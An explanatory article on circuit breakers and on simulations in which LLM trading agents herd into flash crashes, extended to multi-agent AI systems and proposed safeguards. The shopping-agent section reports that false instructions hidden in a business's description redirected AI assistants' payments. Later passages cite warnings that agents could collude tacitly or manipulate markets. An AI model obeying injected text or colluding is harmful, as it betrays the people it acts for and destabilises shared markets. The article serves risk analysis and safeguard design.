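China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes, and trading paused. The fall reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming, less than half an hour after the market had opened. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, saying it had done more harm than good.

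The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had reason to hurry. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, because China's currency was falling and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also fell by roughly another 10% between the breaker's suspension and the end of January, so the breaker can't have been the only cause of the decline.

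### Does a halt attract the price?

China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being trapped by a halt sell early and push the price towards the threshold that triggers it.

The stop-loss model shows how this could work. With 500 traders whose limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, a shock of 2.6% leads to a total fall of 5.2%. If the exchange will halt trading after a 7% fall, the 150 traders with limits between 7% and 10% risk being trapped, so they move their limits to between 5% and 7%. In that range, each 1% fall now triggers 125 sales instead of 50, and the feedback gain rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The same 2.6% shock now leads to a 7% fall, which triggers the halt.

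*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with traders who plan ahead. In its model, a market-wide breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance that they fall far enough to trigger it.

Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwanese shares, whose prices could not move by more than 7% in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for an effect near the lower limit was weak. If fear of being trapped in a falling share caused the effect, it should have been stronger near the lower limit. After the four US halts of March 2020, a working group of exchanges and other firms found no significant magnet effect and concluded that the halts had calmed the market. However, the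 group's members had helped to design and run the system, and four halts in ten days is a small sample.

The effect is hard to measure because a price that has just fallen by 6% is usually volatile already and may well fall another 1% whether or not there is a threshold at 7%. A fair test would compare equally volatile markets with and without a threshold.

Trading pauses can have drawbacks even if they don't pull the price towards the level that triggers them. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied pauses in single shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The pauses helped traders find a new price, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards.

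### Four hundred agents and a headline

Wang and Saxena also tested safeguards in a simulated market with LLM agents. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description included recent prices and the agent's position, which was 300 shares either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions also included a headline about an SEC investigation of the company.

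DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold their whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had fallen by 6% and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

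The researchers then simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that bought and sold as often as the models had. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, because the most popular academic design took at least that long. The agents did not all decide at the same moment. Value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Price impact could rise fivefold when the market became volatile.

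One of three shocks arrived ten minutes into the hour. A false headline, which did not change the share's value, lowered the price by 0.1% without any agents. A moderate sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered it by 2.6%. A heavy sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowered it by 9.2%, about as far as the Dow fell on 6 May 2010.

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. A crash followed the headline in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, all three models produced a crash in every run, and the average fall was about 9.6%.

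Those 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, the same number as in the moderate sale that the market could absorb. Timing explains much of the difference. If sellers supply R shares a second, the price stops falling when the value traders buy at the same rate, which they do at R/80 dollars below $100. The moderate sale supplied 200 shares a second, so the formula gives a fall of $2.50, close to the simulated result. The headline reached 14 out of 15 agents, who sold within 240 seconds, at about 467 shares a second. At that rate, the formula gives a fall of $5.83. The rest of the fall probably came from orders that arrived close together and from the rise in price impact.

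The agents could also make a crash worse without any headline. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the heavy sale lowered the price by 17.3% instead of 9.2%. These agents sold two-thirds of their shares at least 5% below value, and their owners ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept the shares. Luna's agents did not trade on prices, so they made no difference.

### The same loss limit, two outcomes

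Wang and Saxena tested two safeguards that work without the language model. An automatic halt froze the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price fell within a minute by three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market. A loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. They also simulated the exchange's limit up-limit down pause. The table shows the average largest fall in price. Every row except the first is for a market with 400 DeepSeek agents.

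| Safeguard | After the headline | After the moderate sale | After the heavy sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. This happened because its five-minute average falls along with the price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average over the last five minutes is $96.80. The lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price is still inside the limits. After the heavy sale, the pause started about twice per run, but the agents still deepened that fall.

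The loss limit only stops an agent from trading. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares, at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks set off a chain of sales that cut the price by more than half. Selling 120,000 shares almost at once would lower the price by $48 even at the calm market's price impact, and the impact rises as the price falls. Adding the automatic halt didn't prevent the collapse after the heavy sale, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

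With 400 investors, a stop-loss was far worse than a rule that only stops trading. A test of one agent would not have revealed this, since for one investor the stop-loss looks safer because it limits the loss.

### Slower, faster and more varied agents

The researchers then varied the agents. Except in the row with mixed models, the agents below follow DeepSeek's decisions, and none has a safeguard.

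| Change | Headline runs that crash with 200 agents | With 400 agents | Fall after the heavy sale with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| A decision every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own interval, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

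Faster agents made the heavy sale much more damaging because they sold sooner as the price fell. Giving each agent its own interval helped most after the headline, but 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Their average interval was also longer, at 330 seconds instead of 240, so some of the benefit may come from slower trading rather than varied timing.

Mixing models did nothing to prevent the headline crash, because all three sell on the headline. It helped after the heavy sale, because a third of the agents followed Luna. In the row with five kinds of investor, the prompt described the agent's owner as, for example, a retiree or a long-term saver. This variety made the Luna agents more dangerous. Some became momentum traders that sold when prices fell, and 400 of them deepened the price fall after the heavy sale from 9.2% to 12.7%.

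With the automatic halt and the loss limit together, the largest fall stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the result without agents in every setting tested. These safeguards respond to prices and losses, so they work the same way whichever model makes the decisions.

### False alarms and missing buyers

An automatic halt that responds to small moves will also go off when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts. The two safeguards together still kept falls within 1.5 points of the result without agents. Real markets are more volatile at some hours than others, so a trigger based on calm trading might cause more false alarms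 than it did in the simulation.

A halt could also trap investors in a share that really has lost value. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's true value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With both safeguards, the price ended within 0.1% of that value. Investors lost more when their agents sold as the price fell than when the agents stopped trading.

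The result depends on who stops trading. In the simulation, the automatic halt applies only to the LLM agents, which are mostly sellers. The value traders keep trading, and they know what the share is worth and never run out of money. On 6 May 2010, many market makers' automatic stops triggered at once, and the bids disappeared. If LLM agents became important market makers, the halt that worked in the simulation could remove buyers from a real market.

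The market's prices moved about as easily as those of a thinly traded share. In markets 2 to 10 times deeper, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to depth. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood, though they would all have to hold the same share and act on the same model's decisions.

To check that the measured decisions were realistic, the researchers had Luna make each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, using the changing simulated prices. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as before.

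### What regulators want in late 2026

In her June speech, Sarah Breeden said simulations could explore whether markets need a stronger safeguard, something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to check everything agents do, and that more sophisticated accountability rules may be needed.

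Her speech listed questions and made no proposal, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* emphasised the kill switch. A switch that stops all trading would not require identifying AI agents, but it would also stop buyers. A switch for AI agents alone would require identifying which orders come from them. EU rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, which would help, but the identifier doesn't show whether the algorithm is about to buy or sell.

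In its July 2026 stability report, the Bank of England asked whether regulators can see and contain the collective behaviour of AI systems. The Bank expects firms to rely on these systems more directly if the systems start to outperform older models in tests. Good results in isolated tests could therefore lead many firms to adopt similar agents.

In its November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, its Financial Policy Committee still sees limited use of agents in systemically important functions and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. In the October survey, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of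 work, not just trading.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, explored how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability in *Monsters in the deep* (2024). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. This warning is compatible with his statement to MPs, which covered only the risk at that time.

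In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) similarly warned on 16 November, in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, that reliance on AI models could lead to herding and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, CNA reports. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of its contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure is little evidence of concern about trading agents. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee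 had sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including some on herding.

The FCA believes its powers are enough for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of existing laws, according to Legal 500. He accepted that Parliament might eventually need to extend regulation to AI tools that give general financial information. The FCA also plans to apply its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses.

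Regulators may already have the legal power to require automatic halts or loss limits in trading agents, but that does not mean these safeguards are adequate. In the simulation, the outcome depended on whether the loss limit stopped an agent or made it sell. A rule that only requires every agent to have a loss limit would allow both.

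## Which lessons hold for other systems of many AI agents?

AI agents also shop, write software and collect data, often while interacting with other agents. Four conditions made markets prone to crashes, and other systems of agents may meet only some of them.

1. All the agents read and change the same quantity. In a market this is the price.
2. They react before a person can step in.
3. They follow correlated rules, so many of them act in the same direction at once.
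4. They take actions that nobody can easily undo.

The first condition makes feedback possible. Correlated rules strengthen the feedback, speed keeps people from interrupting it, and irreversible actions turn a brief disturbance into lasting harm. A system can fail without meeting all four conditions. In 1987, for example, portfolio insurers sold over several days, slowly enough for everyone to see.

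### A $23 million book

In spring 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies cost from $35.54, and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the reason by watching the two prices. Each seller had a program that based its price on the other's. Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath changed its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program changed its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

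0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Because this product is greater than one, the price grew by about 27% a day. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy listed at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds multiply that by 6.70, which gives $23.7 million, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Starting from $100, the two programs would need about 52 days to reach that peak.

With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any mark-up above 0.17% by bordeebook makes the product of the two multipliers greater than one, so the price keeps rising. A larger mark-up only makes it rise faster. If the product were below one, the price would shrink towards zero. Neither program's price depended on what the book was worth, so nothing pulled the price back the way value traders can in a share market.

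If each program were tested alone against a rival's price of $100, the first would set a price of $99.83 and the second $127.06, and both prices are defensible. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if a customer ordered one, so it would have needed the mark-up to cover its costs.

The programs followed different rules and acted only once a day, so either seller could have looked at the listing and stopped the spiral, but apparently neither looked for weeks. Even an agent that acts once a day can be too fast if its owner never checks on it, because an agent's speed matters relative to how often somebody checks.

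The episode did little harm because a seller can change a listing at any time. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy a week later, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

### Hit songs and shared names

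A count of recommendations can have a similar effect to a price. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people, for language models. Each of the 13 models tested ran in 17 separate "worlds" with the same 48 newly written songs. The agents in a world took turns. Each saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one world, the agents knew nothing about earlier choices. In eight others, they saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in the remaining eight, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

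Hashemi and colleagues measured unpredictability as how much a song's share of all recommendations differed between two worlds, on average. If a song gets 10% in one world and 2% in another, the difference is 8 percentage points. When agents could not see the counts, the average difference between two random halves of the population was close to zero for every model. Anyone who tested the agents separately would conclude that the model has stable preferences. When agents could see the counts, the worlds diverged for all 13 models. With ranked lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did.

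People in the original experiment also followed the crowd, but in 15 of 16 worlds their later choices moved closer to what people chose independently. The language models showed no consistent correction. One likely reason is that an agent can recommend only the songs it has picked, so a good song with a poor start gets few chances to recover. In a market, a low share price attracts value traders, who help limit the fall, but in this system a low count puts agents off.

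Reasoning models strayed much less from their independent choices than other models did, so newer agents may herd less on simple tasks like this one. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics. Each world contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed population would behave.

Agents can influence one another even without a shared count. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds, and their prompt contained no mention of a larger group. Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single name, usually within about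 15 rounds.

Some names won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In one test with the names Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third round, agents chose M about 56% of the time. The bias came from how they reacted to a failure to match. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%.

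A test of one agent alone could reveal this bias if it gave the agent every possible history. With a memory of five rounds, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, histories to try for two names and 100⁵, or ten billion, for ten names.

Ashery and colleagues then added stubborn agents that always used the losing name. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. At the low end, one in a population of 48 was enough. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents even abandoned the less favoured name without any stubborn agents.

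Critics have argued that nobody can distinguish such results from data leakage, meaning the models had read about similar experiments in training. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), and accepted that more work is needed. Memory of those experiments could help explain why the agents agreed, but it's a less natural explanation for why they preferred M to Q only after certain failures.

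### Using up a shared resource

In other systems, the shared quantity is something that agents can exhaust. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with games, including one in which agents harvest a resource such as a forest. An agent can hold back or take twice as much. Let S be the stock as a fraction of its maximum, and c the share of agents that hold back. After the harvest, a stock of cS/2 remains, and it regrows by the next round to

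1.5cS − 0.5c²S²

When the stock is low the second term hardly matters, so each round multiplies the stock by about 1.5c. As with the book, the result depends on whether this number exceeds one, though here the system needs it to. That requires more than two-thirds of the agents to hold back. If c stays constant, the stock settles at these levels:

| Agents that hold back | Long-run stock |
|---|---|
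| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 20% |
| Two-thirds or fewer | 0% |

Willis and colleagues had three language models write strategies under an instruction to be either selfish or public-spirited, and then turn them into code. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. A user who tests one assistant would find that the selfish version earns more, so it can spread by imitation even though everyone ends up worse off.

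Willis and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. AI crawlers, programs that download web pages to train language models, sent so many requests to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down. The crawlers were competing for data and did not need to communicate or coordinate to cause the outages.

### Shopping agents and teams

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI assistants shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool gave them the three best matches. But with ordinary search, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

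The assistants also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues calculate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warn that businesses could end up competing on response time instead of price or quality. High-frequency traders already compete on speed. The experiment doesn't show businesses starting to do so, because the simulated businesses could not learn.

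A test of one assistant with three offers would show the preference for the first, but not how businesses respond once millions of assistants share it. Shared weaknesses matter too. With GPT-4o and some smaller models, false instructions hidden in a business's description often redirected all payments to that business.

Agents that work together for one owner have different problems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven systems in which agents cooperate on a task, such as writing a program. It identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checks of the result. Between 41% and 86.7% of attempts failed, depending on the system. These figures come from older models. But better models alone may not solve the problem, because changing a system's design while keeping the same model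 improved results by up to 15.6%.

Most of these failures are closer to Citigroup's error in 2022, when the firm had tested its systems one by one without following an order through all of them. They have little in common with a crash, in which each trader may be doing exactly what its owner wants. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that interacting agents could reason about their own interests but failed to coordinate, much like the language models that had to guess whether other investors would leave a fund. It concludes that researchers still lack a solid empirical understanding of how such agents interact.

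| System | Shared quantity | Too fast for its supervisors | Correlated rules | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon booksellers | The rival's price | Yes, as neither seller checked | No | No |
| Song recommendations | Recommendation counts | Not tested | Yes, one model per world | Partly, as counts never fall |
| Naming game | None, as agents meet in pairs | Not tested | Yes, one model per population | No, a few agents may reverse it |
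| Web crawlers | Server capacity | Probably | Probably, as all want the same data | No, a site can restart |
| Shopping agents | Little in the simulation | Yes | Yes, all favour the first offer | Payments may be |
| Teams with one owner | Messages and files | Often | Often, if they share a model | Depends on what they can access |

None of these systems meets all four conditions as fully as a market of heavily indebted traders. An electricity grid run by AI agents might meet them as fully, because its agents would respond to the same price within seconds, perhaps with similar software, and nobody can undo the effects of a blackout.

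### What other researchers take from finance

The grid is one of two scenarios that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses to classify the dangers of interacting agents. The paper takes the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system. In the grid scenario, trading agents cause volatility by herding, learn to collude tacitly, and produce chaotic prices because they differ from one another. All three patterns have counterparts in financial markets. But the scenario includes an energy market, so it provides little evidence about systems without prices. The other scenario, in which welfare agencies' AI agents end up scoring citizens without anyone planning it, draws much less on finance.

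Both are thought experiments, so they can't show how likely such events are. Darius and colleagues also caution that risks depend on the domain, and that the pattern of interactions behind a financial collapse probably occurs nowhere else.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where the agents' goals differ; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. Its main example of feedback between agents is the 2010 Flash Crash, from which it draws two lessons: fast agents leave people little time to react, and agents that follow the same signals can all act at once. It adds that the second problem could become much worse if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of agents.

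The safeguards that Hammond and colleagues propose also draw on finance. Regulators could require pauses when a system's behaviour passes a threshold, or make agents return to earlier strategies. For the most important systems, regulators could stagger model updates or limit how many agents interact. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2010 trading halt as a precedent for pauses, but that halt may not have ended the fall in prices.

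A list of possible failures isn't enough to predict which one is most likely from a system's design alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection to the 14 types identified by Cemri and colleagues. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification that can help detect failures early, though it still needs testing on agents in open, real-world use.

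### Where the comparison with markets fails

Investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash because the exchange had a record of every E-mini trade, including the time and the account that made it. When agents meet on the open web, the records may be spread across dozens of companies, or may not exist. Someone can also create an agent, use it anonymously and delete it, so the victim of a failure may not know whom to contact.

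A market's price is a single measure of trouble that everyone can see, and an exchange can stop trading when the price moves too far. A system in which agents exchange messages may have no such number and no central place to stop them. If agents spread a false belief or leak private data, the losses may be hard to express in money, which makes it harder to set a loss limit. Markets don't always have these advantages either. Sterling trades on many platforms with no common halt, and some cryptocurrency exchanges don't report every forced sale.

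Messages also spread differently from orders. A sale of 100 shares uses up buyers' bids for 100 shares. An agent can send the same false claim to a thousand others without using anything up, so a model based on order books would be a poor guide to how the claim spreads.

In some agent systems, one operator controls every agent, which is an advantage markets lack. In the example of ten sellers who emptied the order book, no firm knew about the other nine. An operator with ten agents can read their instructions, run all ten together before release and stop them all at once. Bansal and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in this way because some problems appear only when everything runs together at scale. The advantage shrinks when the agents deal with other companies' agents, whose rules the operator can't see.

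### Adapting the safeguards

| Safeguard in markets | Elsewhere | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each firm's orders | Transfers | Caps on an agent's prices, spending or requests |
| Batch auctions | Transfers where agents choose between offers | Wait a fixed time, then compare all the offers |
| Varied timing | Transfers to shared servers | Random delays between requests |
| Circuit breakers | Needs a substitute for the price and the exchange | A halt by the operator when requests or errors surge |
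| Identified firms | Needs a substitute | An identifier that links each agent to its owner |
| Cancelled trades | Needs a substitute | Backups, and a delay before irreversible actions |
| Margin rules | Does not apply unless agents borrow | – |
| Bans on collusion | Does not apply within one owner's team | – |

Safeguards that transfer to other systems still need the right settings. A 30% limit on daily price rises would never have stopped bordeebook's program, which raised its price by 27% a day. A fixed cap of $1,000 would have ended the spiral within ten days from a starting price of $100. The exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's simulation similarly failed after the false headline because its limits moved down with the price.

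Pausing the agents works better in some systems than in others. A seller can freeze a price list overnight without much harm, but supply and demand on an electricity grid must balance at every moment, so switching off the agents that balance them could cause the blackout the pause was meant to prevent. For such a system, Hammond and colleagues' idea of returning to an earlier strategy is more useful than a halt, if that strategy can still cope with current conditions.

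Identifiers would help people trace a failure and let agents build reputations, as sellers do on online marketplaces. Like the algorithm identifiers on EU trading orders, they would not reveal what an agent will do next.

Operators can also use measures that a market can't. For example, a recommendation system can hide its counts of what agents have recommended, whereas a market can't hide its price. Hashemi and colleagues' agents made stable choices when they couldn't see what others had recommended, but hiding the counts also deprives agents of any useful information in them. Letting each agent examine 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding without hiding anything, but didn't eliminate it.

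An operator may not need several agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites research in which a single agent with the same tools often matched or outperformed a team at much lower cost.

Pricing may be the most useful market idea for shared servers. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the number of interacting agents with something like congestion pricing, which makes access more expensive when demand is high. If a crawler's owner had to pay more for each request to a busy website, the owner would have a reason to slow the crawler down before the site failed.
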